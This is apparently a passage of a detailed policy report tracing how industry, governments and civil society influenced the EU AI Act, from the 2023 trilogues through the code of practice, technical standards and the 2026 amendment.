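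The judgment has not made trilogue documents easy to get. The institutions still do not publish them routinely, so De Capitani has to keep requesting them. In 2026 he filed his 27th request since March 2023, this time for agendas and papers from trilogues held between 24 April and 9 June.

Reports to Parliament's committees do not make up for the closed nature of trilogues. Committee meetings are the only place where negotiators must account for themselves in public while talks continue, as Brandsma points out in *Transparency of EU informal trilogues through public feedback in the European Parliament*. According to Greenwood and Roederer-Rynning, he found that these reports are often perfunctory or not given at all.

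*Transparency and trilogues* makes the more practical argument that openness would help ensure that negotiators properly assess risks and alternatives. During the AI Act trilogues, for example, negotiators added a computing-power threshold for identifying the most powerful models, without the impact assessment that the Commission's own proposal had needed. The threshold had not appeared in that proposal or in either side's opening position.

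### The papers companies sent in 2023

Meta sent governments a 134-page table in the negotiators' four-column format. In the last column, where the negotiators would have put the draft agreement, Meta put "Meta's suggestion", with reasons for rewording dozens of articles and paragraphs. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained the table, along with papers from Google and Microsoft, and argued that rights groups lacked the resources to work in such detail.

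That is probably true, and finished wording is convenient for an official with little time. But the LobbyPlag episode showed that a lobbyist's text can circulate widely without becoming law. To find out how much of Meta's column made it into the final Act, someone would have to compare the two, as Hildén did with the lobbying papers on the GDPR.

Google and Microsoft asked for narrower rules rather than none. In September 2023 Google wrote that the Act should cover "only the most capable foundation models when they are deployed for high-risk uses". Microsoft preferred Parliament's approach to the Council's, which it thought would classify too many general-purpose systems as high-risk. However, it wanted to exempt models that a company had not put on the market and to remove references to independent experts.

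Both companies also wanted to limit the duty to tell people they were dealing with AI. Microsoft wanted it to cover only images, audio and video, and Google only deepfakes, so many text chatbots would have been exempt. Microsoft, Google and Meta all opposed having to provide a summary of copyrighted training material. Google and Meta objected to reporting on the environmental impact of their models, while Microsoft wanted to report on "energy efficiency" instead.

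The results were mixed. The final Act requires chatbot providers to make sure people know they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious, and it keeps the requirement for a summary of training data. But it does not require developers to have outside experts test their models. Its environmental provisions mainly require developers to document energy consumption, which is close to what Microsoft wanted.

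The US government had made a related request in August 2023, when it sent European policymakers an unofficial paper with suggested edits. One edit would have required experts checking foundation models to be only "sufficiently" independent. Removing the requirement suited both the US government and the companies, so the outcome alone cannot show which request mattered, if either did.

Microsoft also seemed to follow the talks closely. On 17 October, it became public that negotiators were considering a separate tier for very capable models. Microsoft had already sent governments an "updated position", dated 13 October, asking them to regulate only the most capable category. Corporate Europe Observatory takes this as proof of inside knowledge. The dates are suggestive, but Google had asked for much the same in early September, before the tier existed, so Microsoft's request need not have come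 from a leak. Google asked negotiators to reject the new tier.

European companies joined in at the end of June 2023, when executives from about 150 of them signed an open letter warning that Parliament's text would impose disproportionate costs on developers and widen the productivity gap with the United States. The organisers were the former French digital minister Cédric O, the Airbus chairman René Obermann and the technology investor Jeannette zu Fürstenberg. As a minister in 2022, O had told a conference that "we need more regulation". By the time of the letter, he was a co-founding adviser to Mistral AI, a start-up in Paris.

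### France, Germany and Italy

By October 2023 Parliament and the Spanish presidency of the Council were moving towards tiered binding rules, with the heaviest duties on the most capable models. At a meeting of the Council's telecoms working party on 9 November, France, Germany and Italy opposed any binding rules for foundation models. Parliament's negotiators walked out of the talks that followed. The three governments then circulated a joint paper proposing "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", in which developers would publish "model cards" describing each model's capabilities and limits.

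Two start-ups had spent the previous months making similar arguments. Mistral met the head of the Commission's digital department within about three months of its founding in April 2023, and its leaders also had dinner with President Macron. Aleph Alpha, a German developer of language models, had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, met the whole cabinet at a retreat in August. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that Aleph Alpha used its lobbying papers to ask the German government to regulate applications of AI and not the models. The government adopted the same position.

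This is unusually good evidence of access, and the government's position closely matches the request. It is harder to show that the companies changed the governments' minds. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes Stanislas Polu, founder of another French start-up at the Macron dinner, who was amazed to "see the highest instance of the state make an announcement based on that", but he wrote this in mid-June, five months before the joint paper, and the quoted words do not mention the AI Act.

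The governments also had their own reasons to favour these companies. In April 2023, before most of Aleph Alpha's meetings, an internal memo in Germany's economy ministry recommended making the ministry more "visible" on AI because of the media coverage. France wanted a national rival to ChatGPT. Ministers may have already decided to back European AI and sought out Mistral and Aleph Alpha for that reason. Italy signed the same paper even though it had no company of similar prominence.

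The three governments got only part of what they had asked for. On 8 December, after about 36 hours of talks, negotiators agreed on binding duties for general-purpose models. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when a model was trained with more than 10^25 calculations. An earlier compromise had set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, so the late change was worse for developers. But developers can use codes of practice to show that they comply, which met part of the governments' request.

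Mistral and Aleph Alpha were both content with the deal. Arthur Mensch of Mistral called the Act "perfectly manageable", and Jonas Andrulis of Aleph Alpha said the current version was "fine" after "significant improvements on the finish line".

#### Did home-grown firms succeed where multinationals had failed?

In *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI*, a bachelor's thesis at Peking University, Wang (2025) argues that European start-ups were decisive. Wang compared drafts of the Act with position papers, meeting records and news reports from June 2022 to December 2023. He writes that Parliament had resisted American companies until June 2023, and that the rules weakened only once Mistral and Aleph Alpha got involved.

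Wang tests three explanations: the start-ups might have had better access to their own governments, used different arguments, or seemed more credible. He rejects the second, because the start-ups and the American companies both mainly warned that regulation would damage European innovation, and both threatened dire consequences. He thinks access mattered a great deal and that governments also found the start-ups more credible, although the start-ups supplied less technical information than Google or OpenAI. In his view, the start-ups stood for European independence in technology, which American companies could not do.

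The account is plausible, and the timing supports it. But Wang admits that his evidence for credibility is indirect, because he had no interviews showing whom officials believed, and that he could not get all the documents he needed to establish causes.

A bigger weakness in his argument about access is that it relies on public records. He found few records of American companies lobbying national governments directly, and infers that they lacked the start-ups' channels. But such lobbying leaves few public records, and the papers that Google, Microsoft and Meta sent to governments came to light only through freedom of information requests. The chief executives of Google, OpenAI and Microsoft also toured Europe in 2023 to meet leaders, according to Corporate Europe Observatory.

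The American companies had not really failed before June 2023 either, since the Council had put off its decision on general-purpose AI and Parliament had dropped the plan to treat all such systems as high-risk. Wang himself reports that by October Microsoft was recommending a threshold of computing power to separate "advanced" models from the rest. Negotiators adopted one, which Wang describes as calculations per second, though it measures the total calculations used in training. Microsoft may not have been the source, since a US presidential order on AI used a similar test in October.

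The contrast between successful start-ups and unsuccessful multinationals is too simple, because the two groups were not entirely separate. In February 2024 Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral and an investment of €15 million. Green members of Parliament asked the Commission to look into whether Mistral had been acting as a front for Microsoft's lobbying. According to the journalist Luca Bertuzzi, many people involved in the negotiations had noticed the American companies lobbying less towards the end, because Mistral was doing the work for them. No evidence has emerged that Microsoft and Mistral coordinated, and they could have wanted the same thing independently.

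### Five provisions in four texts

Parliament approved the deal on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council followed on 21 May. The table traces five of the most disputed provisions up to the Council's approval and does not cover the 2026 amendment.

| Provision | Commission, 2021 | Council, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | Final Act, 2024 | Who asked for what |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
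| General-purpose models | No specific duties | Some high-risk requirements, with details to follow | Risk, data and documentation duties for all foundation models | Documentation for most models, risk duties for the most powerful | Google and Microsoft: only the most capable models. Mistral, Aleph Alpha and three governments: no binding rules for models. Future of Life Institute: duties on developers |
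| Exemption from high-risk status, Article 6(3) | None | For systems with only a minor role in a decision | For systems without significant risk, after notifying an authority | For systems without significant risk, by self-assessment and registration | OpenAI, Uber and others: exceptions or case-by-case assessment. Civil society: no exemption |
| Remote biometric identification | Ban on live police use in public, with exceptions | Same ban, wider exceptions | Full ban on live use in public, strict limits for recordings | Ban on live police use, with exceptions, and some limits for recordings | Civil society: full ban. Governments: exceptions for police |
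| Fundamental rights impact assessment | None | None | Most deployers of high-risk AI | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and some banks and insurers | Civil society: all deployers |
| Copyright summary | None | None | Summary of copyrighted training data for generative models | Summary of all training content for general-purpose models | Authors' and publishers' groups: disclosure. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Mistral: no such duty |

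As with the consultation studies, who won depends on which text the final Act is compared with. Developers of general-purpose models lost ground compared with the 2021 proposal but gained compared with Parliament's text, because most models now need only documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training content. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) note in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that the final Act also dropped Parliament's separate category of foundation models. Free and open-source models are exempt from most of the documentation unless they pose systemic risk, which suited Mistral in particular.

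It is less clear that developers of the most powerful models gained anything. They must evaluate these models, try to make them misbehave, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. In March 2024 Corporate Europe Observatory complained that only GPT-4 was above the computing-power threshold for these duties. Developers have since used far more computing power and the same threshold now covers many models, so a judgement made in 2024 about who won would have been out of date within a couple of years.

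The developers lost on the copyright summary. Mensch and the three American companies had opposed disclosing training data, but the final duty is even wider than Parliament's version, since it covers all training content and applies to open-source models too. Authors and publishers are businesses as well, so this was partly another fight between industries, like the one over the Digital Markets Act. How much the authors and publishers gained depends on how much detail the summary must contain, which the Act left to a later template.

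#### The exemption from high-risk status

Companies gained most clearly on the exemption in Article 6(3). Parliament wanted providers claiming the exemption to notify an authority, which would then have three months to object. Microsoft instead wanted companies to assess themselves and show their reasoning only if an authority asked.

During the trilogues, the Commission suggested a filter with three conditions under which a system would not count as high-risk. Parliament's legal service criticised it for leaving "wide room to producers to decide autonomously" whether the rules applied to them, and more than a hundred civil society organisations also objected. Negotiators changed some details and accepted the idea in late October. By the last round of talks in December, Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* treated self-assessment as a victory industry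 had already won.

The final version of the exemption has four conditions, and a system needs to meet only one. It may, for example, perform a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a person to assess. Software that sorts job applications by date would qualify, but software that ranks the applicants would not, because the exemption never covers systems that profile individuals. Providers must write down their reasons for using the exemption and register the system in an EU database, but they do not need prior approval.

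This is a gain for industry over the 2021 proposal, but a smaller one over Parliament's text, because the authorities lost their three-month review period while the conditions became more specific. Day, Iwańska and colleagues (2024), in *Packed with Loopholes*, a critique by three civil society organisations, warn that companies and public authorities could use the exemption to keep lie detectors or systems for checking benefit claims off the high-risk list. The rule on profiling should prevent many such cases if authorities check the registrations, but Day and colleagues doubt that the authorities will have the money and staff to do so.

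The companies that lobbied for flexibility were not solely responsible for the exemption. Both Parliament and the Council already wanted one when the trilogues began, and the Commission wrote the version that became the basis for the deal. Industry may have persuaded them before then, but in the trilogues negotiators mainly decided who would check the companies' claims.

#### Police, governments and facial recognition

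The final Act lets police use live facial recognition in public for much the same purposes as the 2021 proposal, and still normally requires approval beforehand. In an emergency, police can start without approval if they request it within 24 hours. They may also use facial recognition on recordings to look for a person in connection with a crime, but not to search indiscriminately.

The final Act gave campaigners much less than Parliament's text, but slightly more than the 2021 proposal. The list of crimes for which police may look for suspects fell from 32 categories to 16, and the crime must now carry a maximum sentence of at least four years instead of three. Police must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, though they can postpone parts of the procedure in urgent cases. It is less certain how the Act compares with the law in force before it. Day and colleagues point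 out that data protection authorities had already prohibited some uses of facial recognition, and they fear that governments will now pass national laws to allow them.

Governments, not technology companies, seem to have been responsible for most of these exceptions. The best evidence is which of Parliament's bans survived. Negotiators kept the ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, with medical and safety exceptions, but dropped it for policing and border control. The ban on sorting people by sensitive characteristics such as race has an exception for law enforcement. The ban on building facial recognition databases from images scraped off the internet, which mainly affects companies, survived. If companies had been behind the exceptions, more of them would probably benefit private users.

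The Council had asked for wider police exceptions in 2022. Although Corporate Europe Observatory often blames technology companies, it wrote that member states had requested "deep carve-outs" for law enforcement and national security. The company papers it obtained were mainly about other subjects. One of the few corporate complaints about biometrics came from Snap, the maker of Snapchat, which objected to classifying biometric categorisation as high-risk. Gstrein and colleagues add that France, Germany, Italy and Spain challenged the emphasis on fundamental rights in Parliament's text. France had recently legalised AI analysis of security camera footage for the 2024 Olympics, though not facial recognition.

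The role of the police themselves is harder to document. Day and colleagues say that representatives of law enforcement and security services had "great influence" on the Act, but they do not cite particular meetings or papers. Police chiefs can lobby through their interior ministries, so outsiders would see little of their lobbying even if it was decisive. Companies that sell facial recognition could have lobbied the same ministries, but the fact that they benefit from the exceptions does not show that they asked for them.

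Day and colleagues also criticise the Act's exemption for AI used only for national security. They say it appeared in the last stages of the trilogues, but governments had put a national security exclusion into the Council's text a year earlier. Someone who studied only the trilogues could therefore mistake a demand governments had already made for a late concession to lobbyists.

#### The fundamental rights impact assessment

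Compared with the 2021 proposal, civil society's clearest gain was the fundamental rights impact assessment, which Parliament had to get from reluctant governments. Under the final Act, a city that uses AI to look for benefit fraud and a bank that uses it to score loan applicants must both carry out an assessment. A private employer that uses AI to rank job applicants does not have to, although Parliament's text would have required it.

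Day and colleagues write that they and their allies "successfully convinced" the EU institutions of the need for these assessments. The order of events in Parliament supports this claim, though campaigners have an obvious interest in making it. The evidence does not show who then persuaded negotiators to leave out most private companies.

The duty became weaker in other ways. Parliament had wanted deployers to involve the people their systems might affect, but the final Act does not require this. Deployers must list the likely harms and what they would do if those harms occurred, but they do not have to decide whether the harms are acceptable. Public bodies must generally publish a summary, but police and migration authorities may keep theirs in a non-public part of the database. Campaigners will therefore have trouble finding out whether the police have considered the effects of facial recognition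 on protesters, even though the Act requires the police to consider them.

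## Guidelines, the code of practice and technical standards, 2024 to 2025

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but companies could not yet tell from it exactly what they had to do. The Act bans "manipulative" techniques that cause "significant harm". It also requires developers of the most powerful models to reduce "systemic risks", and providers of high-risk systems to bring the remaining risks down to an "acceptable" level. The Commission, a panel of independent experts and a private standards committee then had to work out what these terms meant in practice. Companies had more people or better access than civil society in all three processes. There is less evidence on whether companies got what they wanted.

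### Why lawmakers left so much open

Lawmakers partly did this on purpose. The Commission's own guidance on drafting laws favours less detailed rules, so that a law doesn't lock in one technical solution and go out of date. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues surveyed 29 European experts in mid-2024 for *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) and found broad agreement that the future of AI regulation would depend more on implementation and enforcement than on the law's technical details. At most three of the experts worked in industry.

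EU product law has left technical details to standards since 1985. Article 10 of the AI Act, for example, requires providers to look for bias in their training data and take steps to prevent it. *Standardised bias*, an article on the role of standards bodies, points out that Article 10 leaves much of the technical detail to those bodies. The code of practice had a more political origin, since it let negotiators agree on duties for general-purpose models in December 2023 without settling what those duties involved.

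| Instrument | Who writes it | Legal weight |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | The Commission | Not binding. They explain how the Commission reads the Act, but a court can disagree |
| Code of practice | Independent experts appointed by the Commission | Voluntary. Developers that sign can use it to show that they comply, and others must show this in another way |
| Harmonised standard | CEN and CENELEC, at the Commission's request | Voluntary. Once the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, the law presumes that a company following it meets the matching requirements |

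Harmonised standards have the most legal weight of the three. The EU's Court of Justice treated them as part of EU law in James Elliott Construction (2016). A company can ignore a standard, but then has to prove by itself that its product complies with the law, so most will probably follow it.

The Commission can adopt an implementing act to give the code of practice "general validity" across the EU. In February 2026 the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry and asked for the Commission's reasons for deciding whether to adopt one, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies* (2026).

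### The consultation on banned practices and the definition of AI

The Act required the Commission to write guidelines on the banned practices and on what counts as an AI system. The Commission ran a targeted consultation that gave respondents four weeks, from 13 November to 11 December 2024, to answer 88 questions.

CEPS's *Analysis of EU AI Office stakeholder consultations* (2025), which the Commission paid for, covers the nearly 400 replies. Industry sent the largest share, 47.2%, while civil society organisations sent 14.1%, academics 10.7%, public authorities 8.1% and citizens 5.74%. *European Commission releases analysis of stakeholder feedback on AI definitions* (2025), a notice reposted by Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC, calls the industry share a majority, but it is less than half.

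Respondents chose their own category, so these figures are approximate. The industry total includes everyone who ticked "deployer of an AI system", which could describe a hospital or a city council. The citizen share understates how many individuals replied. Almost a fifth of respondents said they were answering in a personal capacity, and many of them probably ticked "academia" or "others". That is still a smaller share than in the 2020 consultation on AI, which was open for four times as long and received a third of its replies from individuals.

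#### What respondents asked for

The Act defines AI as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and "infers" from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. Respondents scored each part of the definition from 1 to 10 by how much it needed clarification. Inference got the top score from 142 respondents, and "machine-based system" got the lowest from 125.

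Many respondents wanted the guidelines to exclude traditional software, including simple statistical methods such as logistic regression, which estimates the probability of an outcome from a few known factors. FEDMA's *Multi-stakeholder consultation for Commission guidelines* (2024), a submission from a data-driven marketing trade association, contrasted AI that learns with systems that follow "static, deterministic, hard-coded rules". Other respondents worried that developers would relabel AI as ordinary software to avoid the Act.

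Respondents disagreed about where the bans should draw the line between persuasion and manipulation. Many wanted common advertising techniques to stay legal unless they caused significant harm. CAIDP Europe, a civil society group, wanted the guidelines to state explicitly that the bans applied to private companies, and to treat "dark patterns" as manipulative. Dark patterns are designs that trick people into a choice, such as a subscription that is much harder to cancel than to start.

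CEPS mostly attributes the requests on the definition to "many respondents", without separating industry from civil society, so its report doesn't show whether only companies wanted to exclude logistic regression. Arto Lanamäki, a researcher at the University of Oulu, had to make an access-to-documents request to see what industry organisations and academics had written (Lanamäki (2025), in *Stakeholder consultations on AI guidelines*).

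#### What the guidelines did

The Commission published the guidelines on banned practices on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans had begun to apply, and those on the definition of AI on 6 February. Both sides got some of what they had asked for. The definition guidelines exclude basic data processing and simple prediction systems. They also mention logistic regression as a method that can fall outside the definition, but in a passage about speeding up mathematical optimisation. A bank that uses logistic regression to score loan applicants therefore still can't be sure whether the Act applies.

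Under the guidelines, a system can count as AI even if it does not keep learning after deployment, despite arguments to the contrary. The guidelines exclude lawful persuasion from the ban on manipulation, as marketers wanted, but treat dark patterns as manipulative if the patterns are likely to cause significant harm.

It is hard to say whether the replies caused any of this. The Commission said it had drawn on the consultation, but it published no draft of the guidelines beforehand, so researchers cannot compare the text before and after, as Logeart did with other Commission rules. Some requests also matched what the Act already said, such as the exclusion in its recitals of software that only follows rules written by people.

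### Access to the drafters of the code

The AI Office, the Commission unit that oversees general-purpose models, organised the drafting of a code of practice for them. It appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of Parliament Marietje Schaake. They began in September 2024 and had published three drafts by March 2025. About 1,000 participants could comment on the drafts.

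The companies that develop the models also had separate workshops with the chairs. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl argued that this gave large technology companies privileged access. Their report, *Coded for Privileged Access*, is based on lobbying papers and interviews with participants, some of them anonymous. They found that 15 American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, made up nearly half of the workshop list.

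Other participants had only large online meetings. They submitted questions in advance through an app and voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. According to Dinah van der Geest of the human rights group Article 19, participants could react with emojis but could not unmute themselves or use a chat. Some participants said that the AI Office had promised them minutes of the developers' workshops but never sent any. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, and van der Geest said officials told them then that only minor changes were still possible.

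Google made the opposite complaint in a meeting with the Commission in January 2025, saying that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. They did outnumber model developers, but Google could discuss the drafts directly with the people writing them.

Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* quotes the Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as replying that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that everyone had an equal chance to take part "through the same channels". Everyone could comment on the drafts, but the separate workshops are hard to reconcile with "the same channels".

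A better defence is that the Act lets the AI Office invite model developers and national authorities to help draw up the code, but gives civil society, academics and other companies a supporting role. Developers also had knowledge of their models that the chairs needed. These reasons justify the workshops, but not withholding the minutes from everyone else.

The developers' strongest advantage may have been that they could refuse to sign. A code that none of them signed would have embarrassed the Commission, and Meta and Google had both hinted that they might not sign. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the drafters wanted to give the companies "enough to get them to sign". Campaign groups could also threaten to leave, but the code could go ahead without them.

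The two campaign groups also criticised the AI Office for hiring the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera and the think tank CEPS as contractors. Wavestone helped French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant, Intellera belonged to a partner of several model developers, and CEPS counted Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the groups that such ties could be a political problem, though not necessarily a conflict of interest. Participants said that the contractors organised meetings and summarised comments, so the contractors could have affected which comments the chairs noticed. Nobody has shown that they did so in favour of their clients.

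### How the code treated discrimination

A dispute over which risks developers must look for is the clearest test of the companies' influence. The Act's definition of systemic risk mentions harm to fundamental rights. Under the code's first draft, of November 2024, developers would have had to treat large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk. An example would be thousands of employers screening job applicants with the same model, which marks down those with foreign-sounding names.

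The second draft, of December 2024, kept large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk but created a weaker category of additional risks to consider. Google and Microsoft then asked, in identical wording, for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to move to the weaker category. The chairs moved it there in the third draft, of March 2025. According to Fortune, the official summary of changes described the risks in this category as ones that developers "may choose to assess and mitigate in the future".

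Google and Microsoft clearly got what they wanted in the third draft. The order of events also fits the idea that they influenced the chairs, and the evidence is better than usual because the companies asked for one specific change in their papers. Corporate Europe Observatory infers from the identical wording that the two companies coordinated. They may have, or both may have copied a trade association's text.

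The chairs also had a legal reason for the change. The Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and much weaker software can also discriminate. Brando Benifei and other current and former members of Parliament who had worked on the Act rejected this reading. In a letter to the Commission, published by Fortune, they argued that threats to democracy and fundamental rights were systemic, so developers of the most powerful models had to look for and reduce them. Benifei also suspected American political pressure. The US vice-president had attacked EU technology rules in February, but the US government's letter criticising the code came in April, too late to affect the third draft.

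The final code, published on 10 July 2025, was a compromise. Developers must always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not on the list, but developers must also follow a set process to identify other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. This step is no longer optional, though developers themselves still decide whether a risk they find is systemic.

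The final code was more favourable to Google and Microsoft than the first draft, but it restored some of what members of Parliament and campaign groups had lost by the third. The protest may well have helped, since Benifei met the AI Office's experts on the day of the letter and left expecting changes.

Civil society did better on outside evaluation. The final code goes further than the Act by calling for independent evaluators to test developers' most powerful models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find anyone qualified.

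#### Who signed

More than two dozen companies had signed the code of practice by the beginning of August 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not those on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, though it still has to comply with the Act. It argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta had called the second draft "regulatory overreach", and it still objected after the later concessions.

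The code of practice, which was meant to explain the Act, also needs explaining. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is a study of how to interpret one of its commitments, which concerns who inside a company is responsible for managing systemic risk.

### Who writes the standards

In May 2023, a year before lawmakers finished the Act, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk AI. They gave the work to their Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which has to specify what the Act requires in practice in areas such as risk management, data quality and human oversight.

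CEN and CENELEC do not publish the names of the committee's members, and its code of conduct restricts participants from revealing who else attended. For *Bias baked in* (2025), the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn and other websites for people who said they took part or whom others named as participants. It found 143, of whom 54 worked for companies, 24 for consultancies, 23 for universities and think tanks, and 13 for civil society. It counted companies and consultancies together as corporate, a combined share of 55%. Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees on the committee.

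The Commission has given conflicting answers on whether industry holds a majority on the JTC 21 committee. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (January 2025), the Commission said that the committee had more than 200 experts and that industry "still represents the majority". In February 2026, the Commission told the European Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half, citing a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group had sent to the committee's experts in March 2025.

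The two estimates may differ mainly in how they treat consultants. Without consultants, companies account for only 38% of the people Corporate Europe Observatory found. A self-employed consultant may well have ticked "independent" on the questionnaire even if a technology company was paying for the work. Neither source is very reliable, because consultants have more reason than most people to advertise their committee work on LinkedIn, and the questionnaire's results are on a closed platform, so outsiders cannot check how many experts answered.

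Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who opened an inquiry in September 2025. The Commission argued that drafts and minutes are not part of EU law and that publishing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. It also argued that applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its expert groups would exclude AI companies from the committee. That is a good reason not to copy those rules in full, but it does not justify keeping members' employers secret.

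Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, according to the record published with the European Commission's reply (2026). She still asked the Commission for more openness, judging by the title of the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

#### Barriers to civil society

Sitting on the committee takes time and money. Most experts pay for their own travel and join through a national standards organisation, which may charge a membership fee. One person from a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that it had taken nine months to get access to the documents. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) reports that most of the experts interviewed saw prohibitive barriers to meaningful civil society participation, including the time required.

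Voting also favours large companies, because national delegations vote on the standards and a multinational can join the national organisation in every country where it has an office. An anonymous expert described a meeting where people from seven countries voiced similar opinions and turned out to "have the same line manager". Among the national committees that publish their members, industry holds more than half the seats in France, Britain and the Netherlands. Only two of the British committee's 89 members come from civil society.

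Four European organisations represent consumers, workers, the environment and small businesses in standard-setting. EU law gives them the right to take part but not to vote. The EU also helps fund them. The consumer organisation ANEC receives about €1.37 million a year on average and the trade union confederation ETUC €366,000, for their work on all standards, not only those for AI.

These groups have some influence over how the committee works. The small-business organisation chairs the working group on risk management, and ETUC leads a task group on inclusiveness. The Commission says far more fundamental rights experts take part in this work than in setting standards for other products.

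#### What engineers know and what they don't

The Commission called the large industry presence a "functional feature" of technical standards. It argued that only people who build AI systems know which tests work and what they cost, and that companies will be the main users of the standards. A standard written without them might require a test that nobody can carry out.

This is convincing for some of the work. An engineer can explain how to measure whether a recruitment tool rejects more women than men. But the engineer has no special knowledge of how large a difference the law should tolerate, and may work for a company that would prefer a lenient limit. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* summarises a similar argument by Karen Yeung and Patricia Shaw, who think the standard-setting system works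 well for product compatibility and basic safety but has serious shortcomings for fundamental rights.

The committee has also lacked knowledge that more engineers from Microsoft would probably not have provided. The Act lets providers use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect bias when this is "strictly necessary". James Davenport, who leads the working group concerned, explained in his slides, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, that the committee had not standardised this provision partly because it lacked the specific knowledge to define such terms.

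Large companies have lost at least one argument in the committee. According to an expert who spoke to Corporate Europe Observatory, American technology companies pushed the committee to adopt an international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, for the quality management that the Act requires. A Microsoft employee had edited that standard. It deals with risks to the organisation using it, whereas the Act deals with risks to people's health, safety and rights. Under the standard, a company could have weighed harm to job applicants against its own profits. The committee decided to go through the text line by line and depart from it where necessary, and the Commission later judged the standard unsuitable for the Act.

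The dispute held up work on quality management for more than a year. Some interviewees suspected that companies were delaying on purpose, but they offered no proof, and disagreement about a new subject could also have caused the delay. By February 2026 the Commission had not cited any harmonised standards for the AI Act, and companies were using the delay to argue for postponing the rules on high-risk systems.

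## The amendment of the AI Act, 2025 to 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, days before its duties for many high-risk systems were to start. The new law postpones those duties, moves industrial machinery largely out of the Act, and bans AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent. Companies had lobbied hard for the delay, but Parliament and the Council rejected several other concessions the Commission had proposed.

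### The calls for a pause

On 3 July 2025, 46 executives published a letter asking the Commission to suspend large parts of the Act for two years. They came from companies such as Airbus, ASML, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, according to The Sun Malaysia's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules*. Silicon Canals reported that they belonged to the EU AI Champions Initiative, a coalition of more than 120 industrial and AI leaders. The proposed pause covered the duties for high-risk systems and those for general-purpose models, which were due to start that August. Euronews quotes the signatories as also wanting time for "further simplification of the new rules", which would mean changing the law as well as delaying it.

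heise online's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation* describes the letter as a shift, because mainly large American technology companies had lobbied against the Act until then. That overlooks the letter of June 2023, in which about 150 European companies attacked Parliament's text. The bigger change was at Mistral, which had been content with the deal of December 2023.

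The Commission did not agree to a general grace period "at this stage", according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. But it had already said in June that it was open to a pause if the tools for complying with the Act were late, according to MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (2025). The idea of a pause therefore cannot have come from the executives' letter, though it might have come from earlier lobbying.

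The US government also applied pressure. Vice-president JD Vance had attacked "excessive" EU regulation in February, and Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl later described a year-long campaign for delay by the Trump administration and big technology companies. It is hard to say how much this mattered. The Commission's wider effort to cut regulation began before Donald Trump returned to office, with von der Leyen's programme for her second term and a 2024 report on competitiveness by the former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi. The duties for general-purpose models, which fall heavily on American companies, also started on time in August 2025. If American pressure had been decisive, the Commission would probably have postponed those first.

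### What the call for evidence collected

From 16 September to 14 October 2025, the Commission ran a call for evidence on simplifying its digital laws. In the European Commission's (2025) announcement, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the aim was "less paperwork, fewer overlaps and less complex rules". The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) counts 512 replies, and the proposal counts 513. The table compares respondents to this call with respondents to the 2020 consultation on AI, in rounded percentages.

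| Respondents | 2020 consultation on AI | 2025 call for evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Business groups | 29 | 63 |
| Individuals | 33 | 10 |
| Civil society groups, including trade unions | 13 | 13 |
| Universities and research institutes | 13 | 4 |
| Public authorities | 6 | 4 |
| Others | 6 | 7 |

Civil society's share of replies was the same as in 2020, but the business share more than doubled because far fewer individuals and academics replied. In 2020 people had sixteen weeks and a questionnaire about AI, whereas the 2025 call lasted four weeks and also covered data, cybersecurity and digital identity. A short call on the cost of complying with technical laws was likely to attract mostly the companies that have to comply. About two thirds of the individual companies that replied were small or medium-sized.

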